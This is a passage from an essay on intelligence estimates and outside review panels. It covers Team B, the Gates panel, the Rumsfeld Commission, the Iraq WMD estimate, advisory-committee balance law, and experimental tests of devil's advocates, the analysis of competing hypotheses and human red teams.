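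To limit the influence of their prior opinions, the working group's members took testimony from the estimates' authors, users and critics and tried to base their conclusions on that record. They chose this approach over acting as a "blue-ribbon panel" of people with different views looking for common ground. It could not remove their prior opinions, but it let readers check the conclusions against the record.

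The group concluded that the analysts did excellent work, but that their estimates for military research were so poor that comparisons between the two countries should leave them out. It rejected several common complaints, including the claim that the agency ignored improvements in Soviet weapons, but agreed with critics that the agency exaggerated the Soviet lead by not publishing the rouble comparison. The group split over the remedy. The members who had studied the methods thought better rouble estimates of American spending were worth the effort, but the chairman disagreed.

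The group was most alarmed by how people used the figures. Supporters of higher American spending quoted the dollar gap without worrying about how analysts had calculated it, but distrusted the rouble estimates. Opponents doubted the dollar figures. Many congressional staff believed that the CIA could make the numbers support whatever an administration wanted to claim, though most government witnesses thought its analysts were honest. The group recommended that the agency attach compulsory warnings to its estimates and seek the right to approve the Defense Department's descriptions of the Soviet threat.

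### What later figures showed

The Soviet government began to correct its published figures under Mikhail Gorbachev. It eventually acknowledged spending 77.3 billion roubles on defence in 1989, over four times the figure it had been announcing a few years earlier. Harrison reports that some scholars doubted that even this figure was complete. He also examined a 1982 document that seems to give military spending for 1976 to 1980. Its figures are much higher than any that Western analysts or the Soviet government had produced. If the document is genuine, the CIA's estimates were too low even after the great revision. But Harrison found many puzzles in the figures and could not be sure that it was authentic.

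According to Noren, the CIA's last estimates, in 1982 prices, put defence at 24% of Soviet GNP in 1951, 14% in 1959, and between 14 and 16% from 1960 to 1990. After 1960 they do not show the long decline that the agency had reported before 1976, which had seemed to show Soviet leaders gradually turning to civilian needs. The shares are higher than the 11 to 13% in the 1976 revision partly because they are calculated in newer prices, which make defence a somewhat larger share of GNP.

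Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of Team B, found that the spending estimates Team B attacked as too low were themselves exaggerated, because the growth of Soviet spending was already slowing. *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a critical profile on the advocacy site Militarist Monitor, cites her finding. She is right about growth if the 1983 revision was correct, but both the 1976 revision and Harrison's document suggest that the CIA put the level of spending too low. In the late 1970s, the CIA may have underestimated how much the Soviet Union spent on its military and overestimated how fast that spending was growing.

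## The Rumsfeld Commission, the Iraq estimate and the rules on panels

After the Cold War, American analysts had to judge whether countries much poorer than the Soviet Union could build a missile that could reach the United States. Between 1995 and 1998, the intelligence agencies and two outside panels drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Supporters of a national missile defence wanted to build it soon, but the Senate Intelligence Committee heard in 1996 that some officials were using the agencies' conclusion as a reason to wait.

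### The 1995 estimate and the Gates panel

In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1995, US intelligence agencies concluded that no country except the major declared nuclear powers would develop or otherwise acquire a missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada in the next 15 years. Space Command and the Pentagon's missile defence office had requested the estimate, and the missile defence office probably did not welcome the conclusion. Some members of Congress accused the analysts of tailoring the estimate to the Clinton administration's policy.

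Apart from the accusation of bias, the agencies faced a complaint about certainty. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that they had worded their main finding with 100% certainty, which the gaps in their intelligence did not justify. In effect, they had put the chance of such a missile at zero.

Congress also required the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, to have people outside government review the estimate. Deutch chose Robert Gates, one of his predecessors, as chairman. CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996) lists six other members, who had worked for administrations of both parties. Richard Armitage had been an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, and Janne Nolan had served on Clinton's transition team. Jasper Welch, a retired Air Force general,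 had advised Team B. Gates had run the CIA and Henry Rowen had chaired the council that produces the estimates, so two of the seven members were reviewing institutions they had once led.

The panel had to review the estimate's assumptions and conclusions. It found no evidence that anyone had politicised the analysis, but it was scathing about how the agencies had produced the estimate. Senior managers had stayed out of the work, the original drafter had left, and the final version was rushed. Small changes to the title had narrowed the subject so much that Alaska and Hawaii received too little attention, which the panel called "foolish from every possible perspective".

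Yet the panel thought the evidence for the conclusion about intercontinental missiles was stronger than the estimate showed. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one such missile, and India more than 15 to develop a comparable space rocket. A country that secretly bought the parts would still have to make them work together and build a warhead that survived re-entry. It would also have to test the missile in flight, probably for several years, and American intelligence would notice the tests. Gates told the Senate that the analysis of North Korea was "very strong", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

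The panel itself forecast that before 2010 the United States was "unlikely" to face an ICBM that a Third World country had developed and tested itself, even with foreign parts and advice. This was more careful than the forecast under review, because the agencies had also ruled out a purchase, while the panel thought Russia or China might change policy within 15 years and sell a long-range missile.

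The panel also noticed that the agencies judged different weapons by different standards. They dismissed the threat from ICBMs on the grounds that poor countries could not build them, whatever their motives. They accepted that a country could launch a cruise missile from a few hundred miles offshore, but dismissed that threat because they saw no reason for anyone to do it. Either argument may be sound, but analysts who can switch between them can rule out almost any threat. The panel wanted the agencies to set up a permanent red team of inventive engineers to look for ways a missile threat could emerge before 2010.

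### The Rumsfeld Commission

The defence act that led to the Gates panel also created a nine-member commission on the missile threat, which reported in July 1998 under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. The leaders of both parties in both houses of Congress nominated the members, and the director of central intelligence appointed them. One member, Paul Wolfowitz, had advised Team B. But the members also included the physicist Richard Garwin, who had long criticised missile-defence plans, and General Lee Butler, who had commanded America's nuclear forces and later called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. A unanimous warning was therefore harder to predict from the commission's membership than from Team B's.

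The commissioners had six months to assess the "nature and magnitude" of existing and emerging threats. According to the Rumsfeld Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998), they began with different views about how to respond to such threats and still held them at the end. This does not show that they began with different views of the threat itself, since people who agree about the threat can still disagree about missile defence.

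The Rumsfeld Commission unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that for several of those years, the US government might not know that the decision had been made.

The commissioners attributed their disagreement with the agencies to method. They argued that new missile powers did not need accurate, reliable or numerous weapons, and could get extensive foreign help and hide much of their work. If so, China's twenty years are the wrong comparison. Most of these programmes had grown out of the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile, and the commissioners thought a country with a well-developed Scud industry could fly its first ICBM within about five years. The Gates panel had already made part of this argument when it criticised the agencies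 for neglecting motive and pointed out that a crude terror weapon requires much less engineering than a militarily useful one.

The two panels also disagreed about how much warning flight tests would give. The Gates panel expected several years of tests. The commissioners thought North Korea could test its Taepo Dong 2 missile within six months of deciding to, and deploy it rapidly after a single success. They cited the No Dong, which North Korea had reportedly tested only once and had deployed long before the American government realised. This is a real precedent, but it is only one case, and a missile with the No Dong's range of 1,300 km is much simpler than an ICBM.

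### "Could" and "will probably"

Despite these disagreements, both panels' forecasts could have been right. Suppose there was a 50% chance that North Korea had already decided to build an ICBM, and a 20% chance that a country in its position would succeed within five years of deciding. The chance of a North Korean ICBM within five years would then be 10%, not counting the chance that it decided later and still succeeded in time. The Gates panel could fairly call that unlikely even as the commissioners warned that it might happen. The commission's report gave neither probability, so readers could not tell how likely the commissioners thought an attack was or how far they differed from the agencies.

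People then dropped the conditions from its conclusion as they repeated it. In testimony published by Iran Watch, a commissioner said only that North Korea and Iran "could pose a threat" within five years of a decision. Keeny, a critic of missile defence, complained in *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap* (Keeny, 1998) that advocates of immediate deployment were treating the report as proof of "a new clear and present danger". In 1999 a speaker from Nebraska told the U.S. Senate that the agencies now judged that the Taepo Dong 2 "could probably reach" the rest of the United States, depending on the weight it carried. "In other words", he said, North Korea was "on the verge of fielding" such a missile. The agencies had judged how far the missile could fly, and he had turned that into a forecast of when North Korea would have it.

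According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. 'Serious,' Report Warns*, the agencies also followed Rumsfeld's lead in their next major estimate, describing for the first time both what potential enemies could do over 15 years and what they would most likely do. Publishing both is better than publishing either alone, because a government deciding on defences needs to know the worst plausible case and how likely it is.

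Events soon after the report seemed to support the commission. It had written that Iran might test its Shahab-3 missile at any time, and the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* dates the test to 21 July 1998, six days after publication. North Korea then tested a long-range missile. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, a speaker from the conservative think tank introduced three commissioners and said that these tests, along with India's and Pakistan's nuclear explosions, suggested the commission's work was valid.

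These events support the commission's forecast less than they appear to. India and Pakistan had set off their nuclear devices in May, before the report came out, and nuclear explosions are not evidence for a forecast about missiles. The Shahab-3 had a range of 1,300 km, while the commission's example of an Iranian missile that could strike part of the United States had a range of 10,000 km. North Korea's test is the best evidence of the four because it demonstrated staging (the separation of a rocket into parts that fire in turn), one of the technical obstacles the Gates panel had listed.

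The five-year warning is almost impossible to test because the five years start from a secret decision. If neither country had yet decided, no date could prove the commissioners wrong. But they also wrote that both countries were "even now pursuing" missiles that could directly threaten American territory. On that reading, the five years ended in July 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise*, an anniversary critique, reads the report this way and calls it "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". That is a fair verdict on the timing, but a country can miss a five-year deadline and still be building the weapon.

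### Iraq: agreement among insiders

The Rumsfeld Commission had been fairly cautious about Iraq's nuclear programme. It wrote that Iraq could rebuild the programme, at a speed that would depend on how much fissile material it could get, and that building the production plants from scratch would take several years. The intelligence agencies went further in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, concluding that Iraq was already rebuilding the programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of either and no revived nuclear programme.

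The agencies' own analysts reached these conclusions without pressure from an outside panel. They wrote the estimate in about three weeks, at the request of senators who were about to vote on the war. Much of the nuclear argument depended on high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. In 2001 the agencies had learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of them. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs.

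The government's main centrifuge experts, who worked for the Energy Department, disagreed. They conceded that Iraq might be able to make centrifuges from the tubes, but thought the tubes were poorly suited to the job. The tubes had the same dimensions as ones Iraq had already used to make small artillery rockets. CIA analysts replied that the alloy and the tight manufacturing tolerances went well beyond what a rocket needed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose specialists studied foreign rockets, supported the CIA.

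Each side could cite specialists, so deferring to experts would not have settled the matter. In 2005, the presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the Army's rocket specialists had made a serious mistake in their own field. The alloy was not unusual in rockets, and an American rocket used it too, facts that somebody could have checked in 2002.

In the estimate, the Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau, relying on the Energy Department's technical judgment, rejected both claims. The estimate could therefore report that nearly every agency agreed on the conclusion, although the department that knew most about centrifuges had rejected the main physical evidence for it.

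The estimate's opening summary disclosed the dissents, with the Energy Department's view in a brief parenthesis after the majority's and the State Department's in a separate box. The public version said only that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that some thought they were for conventional weapons. It did not name the dissenting agencies, so a reader would naturally have taken "some" to mean a less qualified minority. Several of the agencies in the majority had no centrifuge experts of their own, so their votes added little independent evidence.

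The biological estimate had a similar weakness. Its claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled. Every agency that endorsed the claim was therefore relying mostly on the same source.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that analysts had shared the assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and so had read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. The committee called this groupthink, and criticised the agencies for not using devil's advocates or red teams to challenge the assumption. The Silberman-Robb commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraqi weapons, and blamed them for failing to make clear how little evidence they had. Both inquiries reported no evidence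 that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but several Democrats on the Senate committee disputed this finding.

Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defence, offers another explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. He argues that hardliners had second-guessed the agencies so often, through Team B and then the Rumsfeld Commission, that the agencies "ultimately caved in" over Iraq. An inquiry into particular judgments would not detect pressure of this kind. But Korb leaves out a simpler cause. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger and more advanced than the agencies had believed. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* cited that failure in arguing against the 1995 missile estimate. Analysts who had missed a real programme once had reason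 to think another one likely, even without pressure from hardliners. Their mistake was to leave that belief almost unchanged when the new evidence was so thin.

### What "fairly balanced" requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 92–463* (1972), requires an outside committee that advises the government to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view, hold open meetings and keep public records. But the act exempts any committee that the CIA establishes or uses. A 2010 amendment, now in U.S. Code's *5 U.S.C. § 1003*, also lets the director of national intelligence exempt committees for reasons of national security. The director's office, which has overseen the intelligence agencies since 2005, had seven outside advisory committees in 2013, according to Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Intelligence Advisory Committees Identified*.

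The Act would therefore have changed little in the cases described so far. Team B, the Gates panel and the panel that reviewed Soviet spending appear to fall under the CIA exemption, the first two because they worked for the director of central intelligence. The people who approved the Iraq estimate were government employees, and the Act does not cover committees made up entirely of them. The Rumsfeld Commission's position is less clear, because Congress created it and the intelligence director appointed its members. But the leaders of both parties had nominated them, so the commission would probably have passed any test of balance.

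Where the Act does apply, judges have struggled to say what balance means. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (D.C. Circuit, 1989), public interest groups challenged the membership of a food-safety committee, and the three appeal judges took three different positions. One of them, Laurence Silberman, who later led the Iraq inquiry, thought that courts could not decide such claims. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia complained that the appeal court's decisions had produced "a legal quagmire".

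Public health groups also failed when they challenged the membership of committees advising on trade. Smith (2008), writing for a federal appeals court in California in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, held that the court could not review whether the committees were fairly balanced because the law offered "no meaningful standards" for judging it. Some judges have been more willing to intervene, and one halted a federal commission's work until it complied with the Act. But most either refuse to rule on balance or defer heavily to the agency that chose the members.

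This is difficult because a judge would have to decide which views count, how many seats each deserves, and whether a view few experts hold deserves as many as one most of them hold. An agency can also claim that a one-sided panel corrects an imbalance elsewhere, much as Moynihan defended the choice of critics for Team B.

The Energy Department made a claim of that sort in 2025. Its secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers known for questioning mainstream climate science and said their Climate Working Group would "provide clarity and balance". Their report, published in July, suggested that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on it in proposing to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The EPA's plans had also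 shaped the question the group was asked. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails in which an official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to that finding. The Environmental Defense Fund was one of two groups that sued, and it chose the quotations, but they come from government records.

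The government argued that the group was exempt because it had only met to "exchange facts or information" with an official. The judge rejected this defence in September 2025 in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (Young, 2025), after the department had disbanded the group. Records that he later forced the department to release showed at least 18 secret meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). On 30 January 2026 he declared that violations of the Act were "established as a matter of law".

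The plaintiffs had asked the judge to find that the group was not fairly balanced and to cancel the department's creation and use of it, but he granted much less. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he declared that the group had been subject to the Act and found that releasing the records had repaired the harm of withholding them. He refused to stop the department from using the report or keeping it online. By then the government was relying on the argument that the case was moot, so he did not need to decide how many mainstream scientists a balanced group would have contained.

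Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, but on legal grounds. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency said in a footnote that it would not rely on the group or its report because of concerns raised by commenters. More than 85 scientists had published a 459-page rebuttal, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine had concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Public criticism probably did at least as much as the lawsuit to make the report unusable. Team B's report was secret in 1976, so nobody outside government could have written such a rebuttal of it then.

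### The reforms of 2004

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 in response to the Iraq failure and the failure to prevent the attacks of September 2001. The Act created the post of director of national intelligence and required the director to set up a process for ensuring that the agencies carried out alternative analysis, such as red-team exercises, where appropriate. In 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A 2015 version assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely".

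| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

This scale would have improved the 1995 missile estimate. Its lowest term is "almost no chance", not zero, so using it would have met the auditors' complaint about certainty. It would also have shown that the Gates panel's reply was ambiguous. On this scale "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, probably much more than the panel meant when it praised the strength of the agencies' case. The directive also tells analysts to explain how a judgment has changed since the last one, which the Gates panel had faulted the 1995 drafters for not doing.

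It would have helped less with Iraq. The drafters had already said which judgments they held with high confidence, and some of those were wrong. Writing "almost certain" instead would have made their overconfidence clearer to readers without reducing it. A stricter account of sources might have helped more by showing how much of the biological weapons estimate depended on one man.

The State Department had already supplied an alternative analysis of the nuclear evidence, and it changed little. The requirement for such analysis might have mattered more for chemical and biological weapons, since no agency argued that Iraq had none, but only if officials had taken the exercise seriously in the three weeks before a vote on war.

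The directive would not have required the Rumsfeld Commission to state the probability that North Korea had decided to build an ICBM, or that it would succeed. Its standards bind the intelligence agencies, and Congress can appoint an outside commission to reassess their judgments without asking it for probabilities.

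## Tests of devil's advocates, red teams and scored forecasts

The 2004 reform required American agencies to use alternative analysis before there was much evidence that it improved their judgments. A 2009 government manual states that the analysis of competing hypotheses, a popular method, "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for handling large amounts of data. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, point out that the manual cites no evidence for this. Researchers have since tested several such methods, but most of their experiments measured how people reasoned, and few checked whether they reached the right answer.

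### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is meant to stop a group from settling too early on the view most members already favour. The group has to answer the advocate's objections before it decides.

Israel gave this job to a permanent office. When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence still believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons. The service then set up a small review department, whose staff read the same reports as the main analysts, argue for different conclusions and can send their papers directly to senior officials. Nobody can measure the department's overall effect, because there is no record of the same decades without it. It did not prevent Hamas from surprising Israel in October 2023, but it may have prevented other surprises. Its verdicts are also predictable because its job is to object, a weakness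 it shares with Team B's declared critics.

Experiments give devil's advocates moderate support. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review in which Charles Schwenk pooled earlier research and found that people made better judgments when exposed to a devil's advocate. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment on teams whose members each held different information and had to pool it to identify the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but they also had more personal friction, which might make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the improvement in decisions may be smaller when the crucial information is harder to bring out.

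In those studies the alternative to a devil's advocate was usually no organised dissent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that she believed came from other members of her group, but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the supposed members agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some groups a third argued for a high award, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both versions, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from whether they believed he was sincere.

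Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to list thoughts defending their original view, while sincere dissent led people to consider the question more widely. In a second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Some groups knew that he believed what he was arguing, some knew that he did not, and others weren't told. The researchers counted the solutions people proposed and rated their quality. Sincere dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

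If the advocate who believed his own case stimulated less thought than an ordinary dissenter, then announcing that someone has been assigned to object weakens the objection even when it is sincere. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. An organiser who makes the panel's one real sceptic its official devil's advocate may therefore make that sceptic less effective. But Nemeth's experiments measured the quantity and quality of people's ideas, not the accuracy of their estimates, and a group can have many good ideas about a missile programme and still get the number of missiles wrong.

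The experiments suggest that an assigned critic is better than none, but that a critic who really disagrees is better still. This makes choosing the members more important than assigning them roles. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams made better decisions if their members had disagreed before the discussion, and other work in which advisers were more useful to a team when their recommendations were uncorrelated, as the formula for the effective number of judges would predict. They add that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense, which is a reason not to organise disagreement as a contest like the meeting between Team A and Team B.

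### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the eight-step analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and rely on evidence that supports a favoured explanation.

1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true together.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.
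3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, marking the item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as not applicable. Give especially strong items a double mark.
4. Delete items that do not help to distinguish between the hypotheses, and consider whether to add or combine any hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is the most likely.
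6. Check whether the result would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and explain why the rejected ones failed.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

The second step would have helped with the missile gap, because it makes analysts write down that they have seen no launch sites. The fifth step is harder to defend, because it ignores all the evidence for a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Four strongly support the first hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. One item weakly supports the second hypothesis, one weakly contradicts it and three are neutral. ACH ranks the second hypothesis as more likely, because a weak contradiction counts as one mark against a hypothesis and a strong one counts as two.

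Heuer's rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that scientists can refute a general law but never prove it. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But few of the claims that intelligence analysts study are that general, and a single contrary report seldom disproves them.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, and Mandel and colleagues report different parts of the same trial. The researchers recruited fifty British intelligence analysts in training, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half of them to half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and told them to use it. The other half could work as they liked.

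The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the prisoner, such as his languages and whether he was employed, and the percentage of each tribe that had each characteristic. The prisoner had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume he wasn't lying. The researchers could calculate the right answer by applying Bayes' rule to these percentages, treating the twelve facts as independent.

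The table shows that answer and two others that follow from the same figures. In the last column, an item counts as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half of the tribe's members would match the prisoner on it.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the twelve facts alone | Probability with population share included | Inconsistent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | 5 |
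| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | 7 |

The correct choice was Conda, but counting inconsistent items leaves three tribes tied for first and puts Dengo, the second most likely, last. Conda does have the fewest marks if the analyst deletes the two items that count against all four tribes and gives a double mark wherever 10% or fewer of a tribe would match. The instructions allow deletions and double marks but do not specify exactly when to use them, so two careful analysts could follow all eight steps and reach different conclusions.

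ACH also has no step for using the population shares, which are the priors in this problem. Someone who evaluated the twelve facts perfectly but ignored the shares would choose Acanda, the smallest tribe, by a narrow margin. Only 3 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group used the shares, compared with 13 of the 25 in the control group.

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the right tribe (36%), as did 8 of the 24 in the control group who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from ACH lowering accuracy by about 24 percentage points to raising it by about 29, so it does not show that ACH makes no difference. The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Their average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

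The analysts' probabilities were incoherent. The prisoner belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four figures should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. Someone who knew nothing and said 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 0.13, much smaller than either group's. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' figures contained very little information about which tribe was more likely, and that this made it harder to detect any effect of the technique.

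Analysts who used ACH were much better than the control group at recognising which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the control group. But the ACH analysts who rated the facts best were no more accurate than other ACH analysts, perhaps because the technique then made poor use of what they had noticed.

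Most of the analysts trained in ACH did not follow the technique exactly. Only five relied on the inconsistent evidence alone, as the fifth step requires, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Nine reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. The trial therefore measured the effect of training people in ACH, which is what an agency would be paying for, rather than the effect of ACH done perfectly. It also cast doubt on how often analysts rely solely on supporting evidence, since only four of the 20 control analysts whose approach the researchers could classify did so.

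Supporters of ACH can reasonably object that analysts working on real intelligence problems do not have census data. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tried to meet a related objection by using vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely", and some of it came from informants with reliability ratings. Because the vague evidence had no single correct interpretation, the researchers could not measure accuracy. They instead checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of these checks.

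Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency. This may matter more for intelligence work than the results about tribes. A matrix with a row for each report about Iraq's mobile laboratories would have counted Curveball's account several times unless someone knew to combine the rows.

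Some earlier results were more favourable to ACH. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a comparison by Robert Folker of the US Air Force, who found in 2000 that ACH had significant advantages over less formal methods. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without analytic experience, partly because the experienced group had less of it to begin with. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist and a published critic of ACH, is an author of both papers on the tribe experiment and of the one on graffiti. A trial that supporters of ACH had helped to design would be more persuasive, though his involvement is no reason to reject the findings.

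### Repairing the numbers afterwards

Correcting the analysts' estimates statistically improved them more than the training had. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. Estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30%, for example, would become 15, 25, 35 and 25%. This reduced the average error for all fifty analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected estimates reduced it to 0.09, a total improvement of 61%.

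Much of that improvement came from cancelling noise. If people answer at random, the average of their corrected answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which has an error of about 0.13. Only the further reduction to 0.09 reflects what the analysts knew about the prisoner. Still, the correction takes almost no effort, and groups of three analysts achieved most of the gain. It requires analysts to give numbers, which the commissioners and estimators of earlier decades usually did not do.

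Statistical correction can also make estimates bolder. Mandel and colleagues cite a study which found that intelligence analysts' real strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving their probabilities closer to 0 or 1 removed much of the bias. This is an important exception to the overconfidence in the cases described so far. The famous failures are a poor sample of analysts' work, because historians seldom write about the routine forecasts that were correct. An agency that responds to every failure by telling its analysts to be more cautious could make those routine forecasts worse.

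### A second team and the compound in Abbottabad

A red team is supposed to find errors that the original analysts can no longer see because they have worked on a problem for too long. For intelligence judgments, people who did not work on the original assessment get its evidence and reasoning, look for other explanations and report their own estimate. There is little experimental evidence on whether this makes estimates more accurate, so most of the argument for it rests on individual cases.

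The best-known recent example is the hunt for Osama bin Laden. By spring 2011, CIA analysts suspected he was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but their evidence was circumstantial. According to WUSF (2014), an American public radio station, the lead analyst put the probability at 90 or 95%, the CIA's deputy director at 60%, and other analysts at 40%. Shortly before the raid, a team at the National Counterterrorism Center that had not built the case reviewed the evidence, and its members reportedly gave lower figures than the lead analyst.

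Michael Morell, the deputy director, later attributed the spread in confidence to people's experience. They had read the same reports on Abbottabad, but those who had spent recent years catching terrorists were confident, while Morell was less sure because he remembered how convincing the case against Iraq had looked.

President Barack Obama found the discussion confusing. He said afterwards that it had been "a 55-45 situation", and other accounts say he called it a coin flip. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* quotes him complaining that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

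Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single figure with no logical loss. Suppose three advisers give the president estimates of 95, 60 and 40% that bin Laden is in the compound, and he has no reason to trust one adviser more than another. The probability is then the average, 65%. A decision-maker who sees a range from 40 to 95% may instead conclude that nobody knows and treat the probability as 50%, which is close to the bottom of that range. If he would order a raid at 60% but not at 50%, the misreading would change his decision.

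A second team makes this mistake easier. More estimates can widen the range between the highest and lowest but can never narrow it. A president who measures uncertainty by that range will feel less certain whenever a review widens it, even if the average stays the same. The range can also understate the uncertainty, as it did in the American missile estimates of 1960, when all the services' figures were far above the truth.

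Kay disputes the claim that Obama settled on 50%. He thinks Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and that an exact-looking percentage did not help him decide. Kay has a point about false precision, since no calculation produced the 95%. But Obama still had to weigh the chance of success against the risk to the soldiers and to relations with Pakistan, and his decision would have depended on that chance even if nobody had put a number on it.

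The single figure leaves out how easily new evidence might change it. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts use the word "confidence" to describe this. Suppose the estimate is 65%, and another month of surveillance has a 60% chance of raising it to 95% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 20%. Waiting could be worthwhile. If nothing the CIA could learn in a month would change the estimate, waiting would only increase the risk of a leak. A red team could help a president more by identifying evidence that would change the figure than by supplying another figure.

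Bin Laden was in the compound, but only a series of forecasts could show whether the lead analyst was the best judge.

### The forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, collected such a series between 2011 and 2015. It paid university teams to recruit forecasters and submit daily probabilities for several hundred questions about world affairs, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Every question had a deadline and an answer that outsiders could check. The organisers graded the forecasts with the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the other teams.

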